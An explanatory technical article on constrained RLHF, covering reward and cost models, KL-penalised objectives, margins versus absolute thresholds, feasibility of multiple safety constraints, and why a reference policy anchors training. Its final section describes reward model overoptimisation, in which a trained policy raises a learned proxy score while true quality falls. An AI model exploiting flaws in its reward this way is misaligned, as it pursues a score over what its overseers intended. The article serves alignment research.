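# Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback with several utility thresholds and a reference policy

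## Reward models, utility models and constraints

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to maximise one learned score of its answers, usually for helpfulness, while requiring other learned scores, for properties such as harmlessness or truthfulness, to reach set levels on average. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets these levels relative to the model before training, whose average score on each safety property the trained model must beat by a chosen margin.

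The method extends ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of a longer "post-training" process, which also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Prompts, responses and policies

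A prompt x is the text given to a language model, and a response y is the complete text the model produces. The model generates the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each token. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives probabilities to actions, so the literature treats a language model as a policy and writes it as π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x.

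In most reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times in an environment that changes as it acts. The language setting is simpler because, as Lambert explains, an episode usually consists of one prompt and one response, with a single score at the end. A policy's average score is taken over prompts and the responses the policy would give to them.

### The three stages of RLHF

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

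The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which is the fixed starting point for the later stages.

In the second stage, people compare responses instead of writing them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number, r(x,y).

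Getting from "this one is better" to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Two responses with equal scores split the votes evenly. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by one point adds 0.31 to this loss; a pair that it orders wrongly by one point adds 1.31.

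Only differences between scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The lack of a natural zero does not matter when training only maximises the score, but a threshold such as "at least 2" has no meaning until someone fixes where 0 lies.

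The scores are also noisy because reward models learn from noisy human judgements. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and its reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were not in the training data.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

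### KL divergence and the training objective

Training in the third stage does not chase the reward alone. It also pays a penalty for departing from the reference policy, chiefly because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same responses,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)].

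Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, an answer and a refusal, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A trained policy that answers 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. At 80% the divergence is 0.193, and at 50% it is zero. It is infinite if the trained policy gives a nonzero probability to a response that the reference policy would never produce. The order of the two distributions matters, since the divergence measured from the reference policy to the 90% policy is 0.511 rather than 0.368.

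With β > 0 as the price of departure, the objective of standard RLHF is to find the policy π that maximises

E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ],

where E stands for an average, first over the policy's responses and then over prompts. In the two-response example, let the answer earn a reward of 1 and the refusal 0, and set β to 0.5. The reference policy then has a value of 0.5. Answering 90% of the time is worth 0.9 − 0.184 = 0.716. Answering always is worth only 0.653, because the penalty has grown faster than the reward. The best policy answers about 88% of the time. With β at 0.1 it would answer almost without exception.

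A response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so training cannot backpropagate the reward gradient directly through it. Much of the work on constraints uses one of three workarounds.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses and scores them. It then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than a second network, the value function, predicted. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipping rule that removes any gain from changing a probability by more than a set ratio in one update. InstructGPT was trained with PPO, with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward at each token.

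**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

**DPO** (direct preference optimisation) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For any reward, there is a known formula for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged this formula so that β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] serves as the reward. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an ordinary classification loss on pairs of responses.

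### Weighted sums and thresholds

All of this assumes one score, but people want several things from a response. For InstructGPT, the contractors who labelled training data were told to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something harmful, while those who evaluated the finished model were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues say that they cared about the second ordering, but that training for it would have required difficult design decisions. A single reward model had to learn whichever ordering the labelling instructions set.

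The usual remedy is to score each property separately and take a weighted sum of the scores. The weights specify how many points of helpfulness one point of harmlessness is worth, but not how much of either the trained model will have. The following example uses three candidate models with invented average scores.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum, harmlessness weighted 1 | Sum, harmlessness weighted 3 |
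|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | **6** | 10 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | **12** |

A weight of 1 selects B, and a weight of 3 selects C, a model with no helpfulness. Neither outcome could have been predicted from the weight alone. If A's helpfulness rises to 7 and nothing else changes, the same weight of 1 selects A, and the selected model's harmlessness drops from 2 to 0.

A threshold instead fixes the required level of harmlessness and lets the exchange rate vary. The most helpful model with harmlessness of at least 2 is B both before and after the change. Any weight between 0.5 and 2 would have selected B before the change, but only a weight between 1.5 and 2 does afterwards.

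*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that when the KL penalty is weak, a model trained on one weighting of the objectives concentrates on the responses that are best under that weighting. It therefore falls short of the best attainable score under any other weighting that ranks a different response higher. Finding good weights by trial and error requires a training run for each attempt. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and the five most extreme improved one property but worsened the other.

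In some problems the search cannot succeed. If A is put back at 5 in the table and B's helpfulness is lowered from 4 to 2, B is still the most helpful candidate that meets the threshold, but no weight selects it, because B beats A only for weights above 1.5 and beats C only for weights below 1. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a one-variable example of the same problem. Every penalty below a critical size returns a solution that ignores the constraint, and no penalty returns the right one. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) responds to the same defect by adjusting the weights during training, but it aims to find good trade-offs rather than to reach a stated level.

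How much this defect matters for language models depends on which policies are available. A policy that behaves like A half the time and like C the other half averages 2.5 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, which is better than the weakened B. If such mixtures are allowed, the gaps that defeat a weighted sum disappear. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) make the general point in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the KL-penalised problem is concave over all possible policies but not over the parameters of a neural network. In the idealised problem over all policies, if some policy exceeds every threshold, there is a set of weights whose best policy is exactly the solution of the constrained problem. These weights are the multipliers, so setting thresholds in effect leaves the weights to be found during training.

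A weighted sum always has a best candidate, but a threshold can be impossible to meet. In the table, for example, no candidate reaches a harmlessness of 5. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which adds constraints to GRPO, lists as a limitation that it is unclear how to choose thresholds that some policy can meet.

### From constrained decision processes to Safe RLHF

Maximising one quantity subject to limits on others is an idea much older than language models. Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from state to state, and a reward. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the version with limits. This version adds cost functions c₁, …, c_m and bounds b₁, …, b_m, and allows only policies whose expected discounted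 total cost of each type i is at most b_i. The goal is to find the allowed policy with the highest expected reward. When each episode is one prompt and one response, the expected total cost is the average cost per response.

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, brought this framework into RLHF. Their main change was to have people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, before any training. In their example, a prompt asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other starts to lay out a plan, which does more of what the user asked but is more harmful. An annotator who has to give a single overall ranking must decide on the spot how much weight to give each quality, and different annotators will decide differently.

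The annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for safety. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, higher than the 61.65% when the researchers asked for one overall preference. Annotators still disagreed on about a third of the comparisons.

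From the helpfulness rankings the researchers trained an ordinary reward model. From the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks they trained a cost model C(x,y), in which a higher number means more harm. Here the missing zero had to be supplied, since a limit on cost needs a fixed point to count from. Write y_w for the more harmful response of a pair and y_l for the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The loss is the average of

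−ln σ(C(x,y_w) − C(x,y_l)) − ln σ(s_w C(x,y_w)) − ln σ(s_l C(x,y_l)).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, as if each response had also been compared with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0. In the first round of the project, the cost model put 95.62% of test responses on the correct side of zero but ordered only 74.47% of pairs correctly. In the two later rounds, for which the researchers had collected prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, it put about 85% of responses on the correct side. The reliability of a limit on average cost depends on this accuracy. Training then maximised average reward under such a limit, using a multiplier that rose and fell with the measured cost.

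Safe RLHF had one constraint. Huang and colleagues allowed any number m, with each pair of responses compared separately on every property and a separate model g₁, …, g_m fitted to each set of comparisons. These are utility models, for which higher is better. A cost model with its sign reversed is also a utility model, and they used Safe RLHF's cost model this way in their experiments. Li and colleagues combine weights and thresholds by dividing the properties into two groups. Properties in the first group enter the objective as a weighted sum, and each property in the second has its own minimum.

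## Writing down the problem and choosing the thresholds

In the form that Huang and colleagues use, the constrained problem is to find the policy π that

maximises E_π[r] − β KL(π, π_ref)

subject to E_π[g_j] − E_ref[g_j] ≥ b_j for j = 1, …, m.

The first line is the standard RLHF objective in shorthand, where E_π[r] is the average reward under π and KL(π, π_ref) is the divergence averaged over the same prompts. In the constraints, g_j(x,y) is the score that the jth utility model gives to a response. E_π[g_j] is the trained policy's average score, E_ref[g_j] is the reference policy's average score on the same prompts, and b_j is the required margin between them. All m inequalities must hold at once.

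Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, use the same form but allow no negative margins. Both groups shorten the constraints by defining h_j(x,y) = g_j(x,y) − E_ref[g_j] − b_j, the amount by which a single response's utility exceeds the required average. The jth constraint is then E_π[h_j] ≥ 0.

### Converting a ceiling into a margin

Many papers state the requirement as an absolute threshold instead. Safe RLHF puts a ceiling on average cost, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the same problem with the constraint E_π[c] ≤ τ. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) sets a floor J_min on the average score that a protected group would give.

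Converting a cost ceiling into a margin takes two steps. Suppose the reference policy has an average cost of 1.2 and the ceiling is 0. Flipping the sign turns cost into utility, so the reference policy's average utility is −1.2 and the trained policy's must be at least 0. Subtracting the reference average from this minimum gives a margin of 0 − (−1.2) = 1.2. A ceiling of −3 would give a margin of 4.2, and a ceiling of 2 would give a margin of −0.8, which permits more harm than the reference policy causes. In general, the margin is b = E_ref[C] − τ, where E_ref[C] is the reference policy's average cost and τ is the ceiling. Converting a margin back into a ceiling uses τ = E_ref[C] − b, so a margin of 2 in this example corresponds to a ceiling of −0.8.

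The two forms are equivalent as long as the scores, the prompts and the reference policy stay fixed. E_ref[g_j] is then a constant, because it does not depend on the policy in training. Subtracting it from both sides of E_π[g_j] ≥ t gives E_π[g_j] − E_ref[g_j] ≥ t − E_ref[g_j], which holds for exactly the same policies. The objective is also unchanged, so the best policy is the same.

Notation varies enough between papers to cause mistakes. The table gives each constraint as its source writes it, with the margin it amounts to.

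| Source | Constraint | Equivalent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | E_π[C] + d ≤ 0 | E_ref[C] + d |
| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | E_π[c] ≤ τ | E_ref[c] − τ |
| Latham and Moharrami | E_π[r₂] ≥ J_min | J_min − E_ref[r₂] |
| Li and colleagues | E_π[R_j − b_j] ≥ 0 | b_j − E_ref[R_j] |
| Huang and colleagues | E_π[g_j] − E_ref[g_j] ≥ b_j | b_j |

Li and colleagues use b for an absolute threshold, while Huang and colleagues use it for a margin. In Safe RLHF, a larger d means a stricter limit, since d = 3 caps the cost at −3.

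The equivalence fails if anything that was held fixed changes. Safe RLHF ran for three rounds with ceilings of 0, −3 and −3, and from the second round on, the reference policy was the model from the previous round. If one round brings the average cost down to −3 and the next keeps a ceiling of −3, the equivalent margin in that next round is zero. A fixed margin of 2 would instead require a further improvement of 2 in every round, until no policy could achieve it.

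### Scores that shift with the prompt

Refitting a utility model can also separate the two forms. Suppose someone replaces g(x,y) with g(x,y) + f(x), where f may be any function of the prompt alone. Every policy answers the same prompts, so every policy's average rises by the same amount, E_x[f(x)]. The margin is unaffected:

E_π[g + f] − E_ref[g + f] = E_π[g] + E_x[f] − E_ref[g] − E_x[f] = E_π[g] − E_ref[g].

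A prompt-dependent shift f(x) in the scores cancels when the threshold is a margin over the reference policy's average, but not when the threshold is absolute. Suppose half the prompts ask for recipes and half ask about weapons, the reference policy averages 0 on harmlessness, and the absolute threshold is 2. If a refitted model adds 6 to the score of every response to a recipe prompt and changes no other scores, the reference policy's average rises to 3, which meets the threshold even though the policy hasn't changed. With a required margin of 2 over the reference average, the reference policy would still fall short by 2. The shift cancels only if the reference policy and the trained model are scored on the same prompts; otherwise, f(x) remains in the difference between their averages.

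Such shifts matter in practice because Bradley–Terry training fits score differences, in which f(x) cancels. Two utility models can therefore predict every human choice identically, yet a policy may meet an absolute threshold under one and miss it under the other. For this reason, Latham and Moharrami require J_min and the scores to be on the same calibrated scale, with a stated zero point.

Dai and colleagues fitted a cost model to harmlessness comparisons alone, without the safe/unsafe marks that set the zero of the scale. The model ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly but agreed with the safety marks on only 55.4% of responses, not much better than chance. The costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so heavily that the researchers could find no usable threshold. Offsets that differ from prompt to prompt would explain this, although noise in the comparisons probably contributed too.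 A single constant error would not, since moving the threshold would correct it. The safety marks supply the missing zero separately for every prompt.

Comparing responses to different prompts could also help with calibration. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons, and argues that mixing prompts can improve annotation quality. If people judge whether an answer about weapons is more harmful than an answer about recipes, training can use their judgments to estimate the difference between the two prompts' offsets. One overall constant remains undetermined, so an absolute threshold would still need at least one fixed reference point.

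Margins need none of this, and they also work when a score is known only up to a shift. The utility implied by a DPO-trained model is one such score, because it includes a term that depends only on the prompt and is very hard to compute. That term cancels in a margin, which Huang and colleagues use to set up constraints from preference data without training a separate utility model.

A margin over the reference policy doesn't set an absolute level. One reference policy used in experiments is a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. When Dai and colleagues had people check its responses to their evaluation prompts, 53.08% were harmful. A model could therefore meet a margin of zero over this reference and still do harm about half the time. Huang and colleagues call margins and absolute thresholds mathematically equivalent, which is true for one fixed set of scores.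 Latham and Moharrami call the margin a different constraint, which is also right because shifting the scores affects a chosen margin differently from a chosen threshold. Someone who cares about a level can fix it on an anchored scale, measure the reference policy on that scale, and use the difference as the margin.

### Which margins a policy can meet

A set of margins is feasible if some policy meets all of them, and strictly feasible if some policy exceeds all of them, which is called Slater's condition. Both conditions can fail in a small example with one prompt, four possible responses, and utilities that score 1 for yes and 0 for no.

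| Response | Harmless (g₁) | Truthful (g₂) | Probability under π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and truthful | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Harmless only | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Truthful only | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The reference policy averages 0.5 on each property, so a margin of 0.25 on each requires an average of 0.75. A policy can reach this by giving the harmless and truthful response 75% of the time and the response that is neither 25% of the time. It can also give the harmless and truthful response half the time and split the rest evenly between "harmless only" and "truthful only". The reward and β determine which of the many qualifying policies is best, and we find that policy by solving for the multipliers. Any pair of margins up to 0.5 is feasible, because a policy that always gave the harmless and truthful response would average 1 on both properties.

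Now delete the response that is both harmless and truthful, and let the reference policy choose equally among the other three. Its averages fall to 1/3. No remaining response scores on both properties, so the probability of a harmless response and the probability of a truthful one can add up to at most 1. The margins require them to add up to at least (1/3 + b₁) + (1/3 + b₂). Both margins are therefore attainable only if

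b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1/3.

A margin of 0.25 on either harmlessness or truthfulness alone is easy to meet, since it requires a response with that property only about 58% of the time. Meeting both margins requires a total improvement of 0.5, but only 1/3 is available, so no weighting, penalty or training method can achieve it. Checking each margin separately would not have revealed this problem.

The boundary case, b₁ = b₂ = 1/6, has a different problem. The only policy that qualifies splits its responses evenly between "harmless only" and "truthful only" and never gives the response that is neither. The margins are therefore feasible but not strictly feasible. Multipliers make low-scoring responses less likely, but no finite multiplier reduces a probability to zero, so this policy is not the best one for any choice of finite multipliers. Strict feasibility excludes such cases, which is why Huang, Zhang,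 Li and Latham and their respective co-authors all assume it.

The same reasoning gives a general test. Choose nonnegative weights w₁, …, w_m and add up the utilities with those weights. No policy can average more than it would by giving the top-scoring response to every prompt, so feasible margins must satisfy

E_x[max_y Σ_j w_j g_j(x,y)] ≥ Σ_j w_j (E_ref[g_j] + b_j).

If the inequality fails for even one choice of weights, no policy can meet all the margins. If it holds for every choice of weights, and if the utilities are bounded and the set of responses is finite, some policy meets them all. In the example with three responses, setting both weights to 1 gives 1 ≥ 2/3 + b₁ + b₂, which is the limit found above. The test does not involve β, so a larger β increases the penalty for meeting a demanding margin but cannot make the margin infeasible, provided that the reference policy gives every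 response some probability.

A real model has too many possible responses to search, but a sample can give a lower bound on the largest achievable margin. For example, one can draw 128 responses from the reference policy to each of 1,000 prompts, take the best-scoring response to each prompt, and average those scores. The amount by which this exceeds the average over all the sampled responses is a margin that some policy certainly attains on those prompts, though the true maximum may be higher. Passing a test on samples is therefore conclusive for those scores and prompts, but failing one is not.

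Latham and Moharrami use this to certify strict feasibility for a single constraint. They take the estimated average utility of the policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated utility, then subtract the required level and a bound on the statistical error. If the result is positive, then with high probability the constraint is strictly feasible by at least that margin. Their error bound assumes that utilities are linear in known features, which need not hold when the utility model is a large network.

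The discussion so far covers all possible policies, but a particular network can represent only some of them. So Zhang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that some setting of the network's parameters exceeds every margin by an amount that grows with the parametrization gap. This gap is the shortfall between what the network can represent and what an arbitrary policy could do. If the margins are near the limit of what is attainable, no setting can exceed them by that much.

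### What to maximise and what to constrain

A utility fits the objective if more of it is always better, or a constraint if it only needs to reach a threshold. Once a utility is well above its threshold, the constraint stops driving it higher. Dai and colleagues saw this in the third round of Safe RLHF, when the model was already safe enough and training mostly maintained its harmlessness.

Helpfulness can be the constraint instead of the objective. Latham and Moharrami mention maximising safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness as an equally valid problem. Both versions look for a good trade-off between the two properties, but they differ in which level the designer has to set in advance. A company that knows how much harm it can tolerate should constrain harm. One that is replacing an existing assistant, and cannot let its usefulness drop, may find it easier to constrain helpfulness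 with a margin of zero. In Latham and Moharrami's own formulation, the constraint protects the welfare of a group of people. They add that this reading requires a threshold that someone can justify and preferences collected from an identified group, so separate labels for safety and helpfulness cannot be treated as the views of two populations.

An additional utility can be redundant. If g₂(x,y) = 2g₁(x,y) + f(x), every improvement on the second utility is twice the improvement on the first, so the margins b₁ and b₂ amount to a single margin on g₁, the larger of b₁ and b₂/2. When b₁ = b₂/2, the multipliers are not unique, because weight can move from one constraint to the other without changing the best policy. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, if the problem is strictly feasible, the solution and its multipliers are unique whenever no weighted sum of the utilities, with weights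 not all zero, depends on the prompt alone.

Checking that condition also reveals two problems with the utilities. If one utility rewards brevity and another rewards length equally, any gain on one is an equal loss on the other, so the margins are feasible only if b₁ + b₂ ≤ 0. When both margins are zero, the reference policy meets the constraints, but no policy exceeds both thresholds, so strict feasibility fails. The other problem is a utility model whose score depends only on the topic of the prompt. No policy can change its average score, so any positive margin on it is infeasible.

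We can detect these problems before training by sampling responses to each prompt, computing the covariance matrix of the utilities across those responses, and averaging the matrices over prompts. An eigenvalue of zero means that some linear combination of the utilities is constant across the responses to each prompt, and an eigenvalue close to zero means that two or more utilities are nearly redundant.

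### Setting the size of a margin

A margin of zero means "no worse than the reference policy", which is always attainable because the reference policy itself attains it. When every margin is zero or negative, the reference policy satisfies all the constraints, and its KL penalty is zero. The best policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective, so its average reward cannot be lower than the reference policy's. In the ideal problem, zero margins therefore give a policy that is no worse than the reference on any constrained utility or on the reward. A negative margin lets the policy give up some of a utility to gain reward. If all margins are negative, the problem is strictly feasible, since the reference policy exceeds every threshold.

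With positive margins, there is no such guarantee about the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for helpfulness under 14 pairs of margins on harmlessness and humour, which small separate models scored. These are five of the pairs, with the measured change in average helpfulness from the reference policy.

| Harmlessness margin | Humour margin | Change in helpfulness |
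|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | +1.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | +0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.84 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

Raising the harmlessness margin from 0.20 to 0.70, with humour almost unchanged, reduced helpfulness by 0.51. Raising the humour margin by 0.90, with harmlessness held at 0.30, reduced it by only 0.15. With both margins at 1.00, the gain in helpfulness disappeared. Nobody could have predicted these reductions from the margins, partly because the models that scored harmlessness and humour use different scales.

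Learned scores are generally poor units for thresholds. With the same cost model, Huang and colleagues tried margins from −1.4 to 5.4 and Zhang and colleagues tried 3 to 9, but neither range shows how many harmful answers a user would see. The Bradley–Terry formula does convert a difference in scores into a preference rate. If the trained model's response scored 2 points higher than the reference policy's on every prompt, people would prefer it on that property 88% of the time. But a margin limits only the average difference. A lead of 20 points on a tenth of the prompts and none on the others also averages 2, but the trained model would then win only 55% of comparisons.

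When there is no meaningful unit, people tend to tune the threshold. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) compares models trained under several cost ceilings and chooses 1.495 because it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well. Tuning is a reasonable way to find a good model, but it gives up much of the advantage of a threshold over a weight, because the number, like a weight, comes from trial runs rather than from a requirement someone had beforehand.

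The alternative is to constrain how often a behaviour occurs. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for video-game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They first tried to impose behaviour through penalty weights, testing seven values for each. With two requirements, 2 of 49 training runs produced a character that met both and still did its main task well, and with three requirements, none of 343 runs succeeded. They then used indicator costs, which are 1 when a specified behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The average of such a cost is the behaviour's frequency, so the designer can write a requirement directly, such as staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* also uses indicator costs.

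For a language model, the indicator might be 1 when a response reveals private data. If the reference policy does so in 8% of responses, a margin of 0.05 means a rate of at most 3%, and no margin above 0.08 is feasible. Because a rate has a natural zero, an absolute ceiling of 3% would work equally well. Absolute ceilings also work for other countable quantities. *LACONIC* (2026) caps the average length of a response, and a cap such as 1,500 tokens needs no calibration.

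Violation rates and average costs can give very different pictures of the same model. Suppose nine responses have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of 20. The average is −2.5, which is below a ceiling of 0, even though one response in ten is very harmful. An indicator would show a 10% violation rate, but it would count a careless remark the same as a bomb recipe, and it would not reward the model for making a bad answer less harmful. Dai and colleagues found some evidence that graded scores work better for training. When they replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. One way to combine the strengths of both is to train on a graded cost and choose its ceiling by measuring the violation rate at each level of average cost. This relation has to be measured again on the trained model, because training changes the shape of the cost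 distribution as well as its average.

Finally, a margin depends on the mix of prompts. Latham and Moharrami stress that this kind of constraint guarantees nothing about individual prompts or responses, or about a different set of prompts. Stricter constraints exist for those purposes. Suppose one prompt in ten invites a harmful response, and the reference policy's answers to the others leave no room for improvement. An overall margin of 1 then requires an average improvement of 10 on the risky prompts. If the engineer adds harmless prompts until only one in twenty is risky, the same margin requires an average improvement of 20 on the risky prompts and may become infeasible. Averaging utility separately over the risky prompts, and giving that average its own margin, removes this dependence on the number of harmless prompts.

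## Why there is a reference policy

The constrained problem and its solution use a reference policy in four ways, normally with the same model for all four. The reference policy appears in the KL penalty and in the margins, its responses are a source of data for computing the multipliers, and the best policy is a reweighted version of it.

### Four jobs for one model

| Job | What the model supplies | Can a different model do it? |
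|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The distribution from which the KL penalty measures departure | Yes, but it then becomes the base distribution too |
| Baseline | The average utilities that the trained policy must beat | Yes, and a fixed number also works |
| Source of samples | Scored responses for computing the multipliers before training | Yes, with a correction |
| Base distribution | The probabilities that the best policy reweights | No, it is always the anchor |

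The baseline is the easiest to replace, because the constraints use only its average scores. Li and colleagues use a KL anchor with absolute thresholds and no baseline model. A company could also anchor to a newly fine-tuned model and set its margins relative to the assistant it already sells. Margins of zero would then lose their guarantees, because the new model might score below the old one. No policy would be certain to meet the margins, and meeting them might reduce the reward below the new model's.

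Anchoring to the reference policy also makes it the base distribution. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(s/β), where the score s is the reward plus the utilities weighted by their multipliers, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability however high its score, so Li and colleagues assume that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum positive probability. If a filter blocks certain tokens, they count only the unblocked responses.

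Language models usually give every token some probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ needs a score about 69β higher than the others to become as likely as all of them together. With β at 0.1, that is only 6.9 points. But in practice the response would never appear in a sample, so it would affect neither the multipliers nor the training.

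The engineer can sample from a different model μ, but must then weight each response by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x). This correction is noisy for long responses because the ratio is a product over tokens. If π_ref assigns each of 500 tokens a probability 2% higher than μ does, the weight is about 20,000. Without the correction, the multipliers would be right for a policy anchored to μ instead of the policy being trained.

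### A single best policy

The KL penalty also makes the optimum unique. Suppose one response scores 5 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, another scores 0 and 4, and average harmlessness must be at least 2. Without a penalty, the best policy gives each response half the time. The corresponding multiplier on harmlessness is 1.25, so both responses have a weighted sum of 5. Every mixture of the two then also averages 5, so training on the weighted sum could return any of them, including the policy that always gives the harmful response.

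With a penalty there are no such ties. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. If π* is the best policy for a given score, any other policy π falls short of the best penalised value by exactly

β KL(π ‖ π*),

which is zero only when π and π* are the same. In the earlier example of an answer and a refusal, with β at 0.5, the best policy answers 88% of the time. Always answering has a divergence of ln(1/0.88) from that policy, so it falls short by about 0.06.

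### Errors in learned scores

The usual reason for a reference policy is that learned scores are reliable mainly near their training data, and Huang and colleagues make this reason explicit. They assume that the learned scores are accurate, on average, about the difference between two responses drawn from the reference policy. The resulting policy then misses the best objective value and each margin by an amount proportional to the error in the scores. The assumption does not cover responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

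A small error can become a large one because training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a thousand by 5 points and scores all the others equally. The best policy then gives the overrated response 1.2% of the time when β is 2, 13% when β is 1, and 96% when β is 0.5.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in a setting where they knew the right answer. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then trained language models to maximise the proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, but the judge's score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the judge's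 score after reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − c ln d),

where a and c are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The judge's score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to other training settings. On this evidence, the penalty limits the damage from a flawed score but does not produce a better policy at a given distance. The effect of a given divergence also depends on the method. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, diverged far less than reinforcement learning for the same gain.

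DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

The newest revision of the law includes the amount of preference data as a variable. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in a simplified model that the attainable improvement grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best improvement reached, against 80.3% for √M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence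 is stronger for slow growth than for the exact form.

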